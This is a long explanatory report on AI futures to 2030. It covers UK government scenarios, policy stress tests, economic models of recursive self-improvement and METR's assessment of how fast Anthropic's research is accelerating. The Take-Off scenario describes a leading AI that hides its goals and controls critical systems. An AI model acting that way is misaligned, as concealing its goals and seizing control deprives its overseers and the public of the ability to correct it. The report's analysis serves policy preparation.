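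Hobbs and colleagues keep all four classes because they exclude a class only if the evidence rules it out. They list arguments for and against each. Progress could stall if developers hit a hard limit, just as passenger aircraft speeds levelled off at about 500 knots around 1960. But past trends suggest that researchers will find at least some better algorithms by 2030. The consulted experts had little confidence in their own predictions and agreed that no class could be ruled out. This conclusion is modest, because even a future with a 1% chance could not be ruled out.

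The classes also distinguish scenarios by how fast AI progresses, regardless of who directs the research. Progress might accelerate through larger training runs, new algorithms or help from AI systems, and only help from AI systems could become recursive self-improvement. A regulator who wants to know when people have stopped steering AI research would also need to distinguish scenarios by who directs it.

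### The British method and its six uncertainties

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) covers more than capability. The Office chose six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter greatly for the future of AI and are hard to predict:

- **Capability:** how fast AI improves, and whether compute, data or algorithms hold it back.
- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and whether open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, keep up with closed ones.
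- **Security:** whether AI stays under control, and how well criminals and hostile states exploit it.
- **Adoption:** how widely people and firms use AI, and how much they let it do alone.
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mainly replaces workers or helps them.
- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on common standards or compete for military advantage.

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The method comes from an earlier edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which the Office prepared in 2023 for the UK's AI Safety Summit. That edition had five uncertainties because it counted labour displacement as part of adoption. Each uncertainty had a low and a high extreme, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team compared every pair of outcomes and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted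 for the five they found most diverse and informative.

This procedure produces a varied set, but the number of scenarios of one kind is not evidence of how likely that kind is. The procedure can also produce a scenario that contradicts itself. In the 2023 scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce", businesses made only moderate use of AI, with a score of 3. The 2026 edition raised the score to 5, because AI could hardly displace workers on a large scale unless many firms adopted it.

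The 2026 scenarios follow three possible paths for AI capabilities. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks and speeds up AI R&D without fully automating it. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. It automates much of AI R&D, but with diminishing returns, because compute and good data are scarce. If progress takes off, automated R&D leads to rapid recursive improvement, and AI outperforms experts at almost everything.

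These trajectories roughly correspond to a plateau, human-directed compounding and recursive self-improvement. In the slow trajectory, however, progress slows only after 2028, and even the lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than those of 2026. The OECD's stalling class is the only one in either set in which capability stops improving almost immediately.

### What the five scenarios mean for jobs, security and gains

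| Scenario | Jobs | Security | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (progress slows) | AI displaces mainly junior staff in a few sectors | Defences mostly keep pace with attacks | Small gains overall; price competition keeps AI affordable |
| Open Frontier (progress slows) | Large layoffs in technology, finance and professional services; most people find other work, often for less pay | Attackers outpace defenders; operators sometimes lose control of AI systems | Many companies and countries, with China the main supplier outside the US and Europe |
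| Augmented Growth (progress continues) | Unemployment stays stable and real wages rise | AI generally acts as intended; defences stop most large threats | Most workers, though rich and fast-adopting countries pull ahead |
| Transformation Economy (progress continues) | Unemployment reaches recession levels; half of those replaced find new work | Systems are mostly safe, but serious misuse persists | Two US companies, asset owners and a few skilled professionals |
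| Take-Off (progress takes off) | Unemployment exceeds recession levels despite rapid growth | The leading AI hides its goals and controls critical systems | Asset owners and the US partnership that controls the best systems |

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have almost the same AI systems, but real wages rise in the first and mass unemployment follows in the second. The difference comes from how firms use AI and who owns it. In Augmented Growth, firms mostly use AI to produce more, and law and custom keep people involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, firms replace staff, the unemployed spend less and profits leave the UK, so growth falls even though productivity rises. To tell which of the two it was heading for, a government would need data on hiring, wages and the market shares of AI companies, as well as on AI capability.

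The scenarios combine some factors that might occur separately. Take-Off is the only one with the highest capability score, and it also has the lowest security score. If a policy fails in that scenario, a department cannot tell whether fast progress or loss of control caused the failure. In 2023 the department could have compared two highly capable futures, one with a safety score of 1 and one with a score of 4.

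### How the 2023 scenarios had fared by 2026

Nobody can judge a scenario for 2030 yet, but AI can already exceed the limits it sets. In "AI Disappoints", from the 2023 set, capability improved more slowly than many expected, investors were disappointed and uptake was mixed. In reality, the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025, and AI went from completing tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours. In the scenario's successor, "Slow Burn", AI writes nearly all code and the fall in AI share prices moves to 2028.

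Other assumptions have held. The Office expected a few large companies to dominate frontier AI for some years, and they still do. It gave no scenario a cooperation score above 3. Since then, the US government has put growth ahead of safety, and the US and the UK have declined to sign the 2025 AI summit's declaration. The Office also expected AI to make cyberattacks easier, and in 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign that was 80–90% automated.

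Two of the 2023 scenarios gave powerful open models the highest score for access. Chinese developers have kept such models close behind the best closed ones since January 2025. According to the Government Office for Science, an open model now catches up with a closed one in about three months. That delay may matter to competing developers, but it is too short to protect a hospital or a bank from misuse of a new capability.

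The 2026 edition is also less gloomy. In 2023 the Office left out any largely favourable scenario because it wanted to give policymakers problems to solve. It has since added Augmented Growth for balance and merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into Take-Off. The new scenario has a cooperation score of 5, higher than any in 2023, although actual cooperation has weakened.

The scores have also changed meaning, because the Office sets them relative to the AI available at the time. Open Frontier, the successor to "AI 'Wild West'", has a capability score of 1 instead of 3, but this marks a slowdown from a much higher starting point. If a department tied a trigger to one of these scores, the level of capability needed to set it off would change with each edition.

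The Office was also slow to publish the first set of scenarios, which it prepared for a summit in November 2023 and released in April 2025. Even at METR's slower estimate of one doubling every seven months, time horizons grew more than fivefold over that period.

### One policy under the stress test

The Office recommends testing a policy against all five scenarios. Officials ask what would help or hinder the policy in each, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change now. Suppose a health department plans a five-year contract with one American company, whose AI agents would process hospital referrals and book appointments. The department would stop replacing clerks who leave.

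In Slow Burn, the agents still sometimes need people to step in, so referrals pile up in hospitals that have lost too many clerks. Competition lowers AI prices, but the department keeps paying the price it agreed in 2026. In Open Frontier, a cheap open model could do the same work. Attackers also have an advantage over defenders, and a successful attack on the single supplier could stop referrals everywhere.

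The contract works best in Augmented Growth, where compute is scarce and a guaranteed supply is valuable, although staff who depend on the agents struggle whenever the system fails. In Transformation Economy, two companies hold nearly the whole market. If the department's supplier is not one of them, it may collapse, and if it is, it can demand a much higher price when the contract ends. The government also has to support some of the clerks who lost their jobs.

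In Take-Off, the US government controls the best systems and gives its closest intelligence allies, including the UK, limited access several months later. The greater problem is that the leading AI conceals its goals, and the department may have given it control over part of the health service.

Officials could shorten the contract, add a right to leave and keep patient records in a form another supplier can use. These changes help most in Open Frontier and Transformation Economy. Keeping enough trained clerks to process urgent referrals by hand would help in all five scenarios, but in Augmented Growth the department might pay for that reserve for years and rarely use it. None of these measures would make the policy safe in Take-Off. The department would have to keep agents away from critical systems, and even then it would depend on others to contain a misaligned AI.

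The Government Office for Science also tells officials to ask what they would monitor to see which future is approaching, but leaves them to set the triggers and lead times. The health department could track how often clerks correct the agents and how much cheaper the best open model is. It might seek new bids once an open model did the work equally well at half the price. But European public bodies take 12 to 24 months to buy something, according to *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), an outlook from Germany's appliedAI Institute. The price and quality comparison that prompted the new bids could be two years old by the time a contract began.

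### Evidence that the scenarios changed a decision

The Department of Health and Social Care has used the British scenarios in a real exercise. It assumed high AI capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which it then refined through interviews with clinicians, regulators, AI companies and others. The department reasoned that its main question was how Britain would deploy advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. However, planners who leave out the slow scenarios cannot see whether a policy would waste money if AI progress slowed. In the invented example, they would have missed the backlog in Slow Burn.

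The department's case study describes how it adapted the scenarios but does not name a policy that changed as a result. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the 2023 set to test policies, but it also gives no example of a changed decision. The OECD reports on its web page for *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* that the trajectories paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. This shows that other experts found the paper useful, but not that it changed a policy, because the safety report is also advice.

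None of these accounts describes a budget, law or contract that changed because of the scenarios. Some influence may not be public, because officials often test a policy before they announce it. The Office could check by asking departments to record their preferred option before and after a stress test.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The appliedAI Institute does attach probabilities to its projections. In its August 2026 update, it gave a 5% chance that AI progress would plateau over 36 months, a 50% chance that it would continue at its current pace and a 45% chance that it would accelerate. The institute tracks four areas: AI architectures, agents, automation of AI R&D, and robotics. AI tools gather the evidence and human experts review it. The institute considers a plateau unlikely because all four areas show strong progress and investment is very high. It gives acceleration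 nearly even odds because AI has begun to speed up AI research, although people still supply much of the direction and judgement.

Probabilities help when a government cannot afford every precaution. The institute lists 33 measures and recommends 20 of them under every projection, including a platform for retraining workers. Another eight are for continued or accelerated progress, and the remaining five, such as emergency replacements for lost tax revenue, are for acceleration alone. Suppose that one of these five costs €10 million and saves €30 million if progress accelerates, but nothing otherwise. If the chance of acceleration is 45%, the expected saving is €13.5 million. If it is 20%, the expected saving is €6 million. The measure is worth its cost if the chance is above one third, so a finance ministry has to estimate the odds, at least roughly.

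People assume probabilities for scenarios even when none are published. The health department, for example, gave the slow scenarios no weight when it dropped them from its exercise. If the Office had published even a 15% chance for them, the department would have had to explain why it ignored a risk of that size.

The Office argues that more data and calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty, and Hobbs and colleagues also decline to assign probabilities for that reason. A percentage could suggest knowledge that nobody has, and planners might ignore a disastrous future if it were given a low probability.

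The probabilities of the British scenarios need not add up to 100%, because the scenarios overlap and the real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another. Each scenario also combines six outcomes. If each outcome had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all six occurring would be only about 26%. A detailed scenario may therefore be useful for testing a policy even if it is unlikely to describe 2030 accurately.

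The appliedAI projections differ only in the speed of technical progress, and the institute defines them so that exactly one will fit best. It therefore makes sense to assign them probabilities, but the boundaries between them are vague. In 2029, people could look at the same record and disagree about whether progress had been "steady" or "compounding". The institute's triggers for revising its estimates are also vague. One trigger is several laboratories reporting that AI writes most of their research code. The institute notes that AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, so either this trigger has already been met or "research code" has a narrower meaning that the institute should define.

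The figures deserve caution. The institute supports the 45% with timelines from the heads of AI companies, who benefit if investors believe them. It supports the 5% by claiming that no serious AI researcher predicts stagnation, but the experts the OECD consulted did not predict it either and still thought the evidence could not rule it out. The institute gives reasons for each number but no formula for deriving the percentages from its signals, so another team could reach different percentages from the same signals.

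Detailed scenarios are better for finding a policy's weak points, and probabilities are better for dividing a budget. The Office could provide both by keeping its five stories free of numbers and giving its three capability trajectories measurable boundaries. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that a public model will have a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours, or four working weeks, by the end of 2028. Anyone could later check the forecast if METR or another evaluator had enough tasks of that length to measure the horizon.

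## An economic model of when AI research speeds itself up

AI research speeds itself up only if the help it gets from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Charles Jones published a model of this balance in 1995 to describe innovation in general, and several researchers applied it to AI in 2026. The model gives a threshold above which progress keeps accelerating by itself, but the data are too poor to show which side of it AI research is on.

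### The equation and two cases

Let A be the quality of AI software, such as the amount of useful work a model does with a given amount of compute. In the model, A improves at the speed

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × L^m.

Here L is research labour, b measures how fast ideas get harder to find and m is the return to labour. If L stays constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−b), so it falls as the software improves. Companies have made up for this by hiring more researchers.

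Now suppose AI supplies the labour. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(m−b), so it rises over time if m is greater than b and falls if m is less than b. The table shows how many months each doubling of A takes if b = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling of A | m = 0.7 | m = 1 | m = 1.3 |
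|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14.8 | 12 | 9.7 |
| Third | 18.2 | 12 | 7.9 |
| Tenth | 78 | 12 | 1.8 |
| All ten together | 363 | 120 | 56 |

With m = 1.3, each doubling takes about 81% as long as the one before. The whole endless series adds up to about 64 months, at which point the equation gives an infinite A. The model stops applying long before that. The eighth doubling, for example, would take 2.8 months, but a single training run can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

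With m = 0.7, the software never stops improving, but ten doublings take 30 years instead of 10, so people at the time might well call it a plateau.

A return of 1.3 is unrealistic on its own, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Setting b to 1 only keeps the arithmetic simple. With m = 0.65 and b = 0.5, progress still accelerates, but more gently, and the second doubling takes 10.8 months.

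The threshold concerns the speed of progress, regardless of who steers the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that AI could do all the research without people, and progress would still slow down if m were below b. A machine able to design better machines would therefore not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that it unquestionably would. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when AI progress would reach self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute.

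### What past growth implies

Nobody has measured m and b separately, but past growth gives their ratio. If software (A) and research labour (L) both grow at steady rates, b times the growth rate of A equals m times the growth rate of L, so m/b is the growth rate of software divided by that of labour. This ratio is called the returns to research effort, or r. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and nothing else limits it.

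Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares published estimates of r. The central values range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. One study of computer vision gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is compatible with both a marked slowdown and a very rapid take-off.

Chan and colleagues start from central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed there and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation. But these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research, so applying them to automated research assumes that AI labour brings the same returns.

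Tadepalli's estimate of r is just above 1, the threshold between progress that speeds up and progress that slows. He finds that the efficiency of running AI models has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by about 2.4. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second, before rounding, gives an r of 1.07. If staff had grown by a factor of 2.6 a year instead, which is well within his range, r would be 0.96 and progress would eventually slow.

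### Why the feedback was probably too weak in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback into three links. More research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

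The model sets the return to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, which gives the second link a value of 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself only if one more ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

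To see whether AI has come close to this, they compare two Claude models 16 points apart. When the weaker one came out in February 2025, studies had shown no clear uplift for engineers. Anthropic staff later reported a roughly fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is 9% a point, which makes the loop a little more than half as strong as it would need to be.

The fourfold uplift is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is too high. In a post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses the eightfold rise in code merged per day to argue that coding agents alone give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than two. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. An uplift of exactly two would mean only 4% per point.

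However, the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the uplift had gone from two to four over the last four points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, because GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4 helped researchers far more than GPT-2's improvements on GPT-1 did. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

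The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate in their review puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs grow at the same rate as before, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, and an uplift of four would cross it. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is above 15%.

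In a METR note that shares its title with the paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before doesn't settle the question either, because extra staff and compute can also speed up progress.

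### Compute, stubborn tasks and slow training runs

AI systems that do research need compute to test ideas as well as to think of them. One estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other development work. If AI supplied millions of researchers but the number of chips stayed the same, most of those researchers might be waiting to run experiments.

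Suppose the model is changed so that research effort is L^0.75 × E^0.25, where L is labour and E is the compute for experiments, and the return to this combined effort is 1.3. If E stays fixed, the return to labour alone is 0.75 × 1.3, or 0.975. With b = 1, this is just low enough that progress slows instead of accelerating. Progress would accelerate if the weight on experiments were below 23%.

This example still assumes that extra labour can partly make up for missing compute. Chan and colleagues report that, if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Researchers do not know whether experiments must grow this way. A method that works in a small test may fail in a large model, but researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. A study that used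 changes in relative prices to estimate how well labour can replace compute was inconclusive.

Spending more compute on the AI researchers themselves may also have limited value. METR staff paid for agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from one run on one problem, so it is only weak evidence about a large laboratory.

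Some algorithmic improvements help mainly when a model is large. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers might invent better algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use. Cunningham and colleagues make this argument but also respond that researchers may have looked for such algorithms because compute was growing. With a fixed supply, they might look for methods that suit smaller models. Compute is also unlikely to stay fixed, since revenue from better AI can pay for more chips, though building data centres and power plants takes much longer than changing software.

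Tasks that are hard to automate limit the speed-up, as in Amdahl's law, so progress may come in a short burst. The burst may also be narrow, with AI getting much better at optimising code but improving more slowly at medicine or management.

Tadepalli shows that AI research can keep accelerating without AI automating every task, provided the share left to humans shrinks fast enough. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them, and both must improve fast enough for the acceleration to continue. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck, and if AI takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same compute has to cover more work.

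He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. This gives a return of 3.45 for the spread of automation, far above the threshold, compared with only 1.07 for efficiency. But he assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. He also takes the distribution of task lengths from 96 of METR's benchmark tasks, which are self-contained and leave out much of the judgement that research requires. Automation may therefore be a tighter limit than his figures suggest.

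Long training runs limit how quickly each improvement can help produce the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses this limit mathematically. Suppose that each gain in capability leads to a gain 1.3 times as large, but only after six months of testing and training. The effect of an early gain would then take at least about 16 months to double, however fast the research itself becomes. Halving the delay would reduce that minimum to about eight months.

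### Large effects below the threshold

Burtsev calls the factor of 1.3 in that example the recursive reproduction number, by analogy with epidemics. It is

R = χa / σ,

where a is how much better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how fast progress gets harder. Above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they shrink. They still add up, however. If R is 0.5, a gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which together double the original gain.

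His simulations start from a world without feedback, in which artificial general intelligence arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. The peak values of R in the table follow from his formula.

| Value of a | Peak R | Years to general intelligence | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

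Even when R never exceeds 0.18, general intelligence arrives 2.7 years earlier and superintelligence about 22 years earlier. When R peaks just above 1, general intelligence arrives 11 years earlier. A government that prepared only for feedback above the threshold would be unprepared for much of this speedup.

Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match surveys that put general intelligence around 2050, and the values of a to produce different kinds of trajectory, so the model's dates are not forecasts. With a faster baseline, weak feedback would save fewer years. He also assumes a fixed limit to what the current research approach can achieve, so R always falls below 1 eventually, and even the fastest take-off ends in a plateau unless someone finds a new approach.

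Feedback can also pass between companies. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools. Neither would reach the threshold alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. An inspector who examined one company at a time could find each one below the threshold and miss that the industry was above it.

### What an institution could measure

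Outsiders can already estimate some of the model's inputs. Each year, staff at the leading developers has grown by a factor of two to three, and the world's supply of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. The falling price of running open models roughly indicates how fast efficiency is improving, although the companies' best unreleased systems may be improving at a different rate.

Other figures are available only inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much developers spend on running AI for their own research. They also want to know how much compute went into each new model since 2024, how research spending is split between people and experiments, and what share of technical advances AI produced. If companies spend efficiently, the share of research spending that goes to experiments shows the weight of experiments in the model, which was 25% in the example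 above. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such indicators in a standard form.

To learn how well AI labour can replace compute, a company would have to run an experiment, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress. This would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper survey that asks managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would be opinions, but from people who allocate these resources.

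To find which input would be most useful to know, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for his model's inputs, and 49% of them produced a self-sustaining acceleration. He warns that the 49% is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

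Reporting rules cannot show how hard the next ideas will be to find, because b describes discoveries that nobody has made yet. b may also shift from its past value when AI opens up a new line of research or exhausts an old one.

Near the threshold, it would take years to tell whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, even with good data. With b = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the third doubling takes 11.2 months if m is 1.05 and 12.9 months if m is 0.95. In the model, progress accelerates without limit in the first case and slows for ever in the second, but an institution would have to wait about three years to observe this seven-week difference.

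## METR's measurement of research speed at Anthropic

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This finding is based on some of the company data that the economic models lack. Until METR staff examined those data in autumn 2026, the public had only Anthropic's own figures for how much Claude was helping the company's research.

### Anthropic's figures about itself

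In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or added to its shared code base, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure does not measure how much the code mattered. It would be the same if Claude wrote only routine code and people wrote the code on which progress depended.

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic traces the rise to 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and says the rise steepened in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Kwa (2026) derives his estimate of more than twofold uplift from this figure by assuming that code is as good and as concise, line for line, as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him. One reader of Kwa's note replied that his own team can now test more product ideas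 but finds good ones about as often as before.

Another reader raised the case where coding and other work must be done in fixed proportions. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, even instant coding could at most double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means that the proportions have changed, or that engineers now also write less valuable code that they would once have thought not worth writing.

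In a staff survey, the median respondent at Anthropic reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI helped the company as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including hours spent thinking or in meetings as well as coding. The post calls this very unlikely. People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in value. In a survey by METR (2026), participants said that AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In May, METR had already criticised a different Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

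Another weakness of the test of research judgement is that Claude's overall win rate depends on how common bad human choices are. Claude won 64% of the time against bad choices and about 20% of the time against good ones, so it would win about 24% of the time overall if one choice in ten were bad. Anthropic picked the moments with hindsight, and its figures do not give the actual proportion of bad choices.

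Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. When Anthropic asked models to speed up a piece of training code, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But a program can measure the speed of training code exactly, and few research problems have such a clear score.

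In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude leads. Even if the rating is accurate, the other 74% could include the steps that delay the rest.

All these figures describe how Anthropic's staff and models work. METR tried to measure how much faster the models themselves improve, which these figures do not show.

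### Eleven weeks inside the company

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of spending on AI agents, and data on how efficient the company's algorithms had become. Two Anthropic researchers spent much of their time collecting data and discussing it with METR. The interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

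Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR needed mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it.

The assessors had not expected to find much acceleration. In METR's view, a marked speed-up would be surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The assessors' change of mind is some evidence that what they saw was persuasive,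 though only most of the METR staff on the project agreed with the conclusion.

### The estimate of 1.9 and its comparison period

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

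In its looser overall judgement, METR puts the current pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Other ways of analysing the index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end, which would mean little acceleration, is well below the confidence interval, so the interval understates how much the estimate depends on the method.

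The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make its recent pace look faster. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to how fast capability grew.

The first explanation would not require a large error. If Anthropic's pace in the earlier period was a quarter below its underlying trend, the acceleration relative to that trend is 1.9 × 0.75, or about 1.4. METR lists unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 as one reason its estimate may be too high.

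The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's technical report on that model, put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training ended between July and October. As thezvi concedes, someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. An institution that watched only those models would have had weaker evidence of the acceleration, and had it later.

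AECI also covers only certain kinds of work. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Models may be improving more slowly at messier work. But AECI could also understate progress, because METR saw signs that it has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

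### Causes, bottlenecks and the missing evidence

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this number very uncertain. If that guess is right and progress now runs at twice the old pace, it would run at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

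People still do the research at Anthropic. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them and much less by doing work on its own, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a speed-up in one person's work doesn't speed up the company by the same amount.

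METR looked for bottlenecks, including compute for experiments, and found none likely to stop progress within 12 months. Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding from the published report, so it deserves less weight than the estimate of 1.9, where the public can at least see the index and the comparison periods.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR, which had submitted a report of about 100 pages, acknowledges that the public must now rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Even the full evidence would not settle the matter, because much of it allowed several interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

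ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that a precise account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could guide competitors, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That is a fair reason to keep training methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding the same material from a government, and thezvi wants Congress to subpoena it.

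In the public version of its August report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used one of the company's own indicators to calculate a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

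### Cotra's calculation of a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that it has sped them up about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Her calculation has three steps. AI capability grows through more training compute and through better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply the whole increase. Let s be the share of the old progress that came from software. To double overall progress, software must then improve

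(1 + s) / s

times as fast as before. That is 2.5 times if software supplied two-thirds of the old progress, and 3 times if it supplied half. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

The second step accounts for the compute researchers need to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

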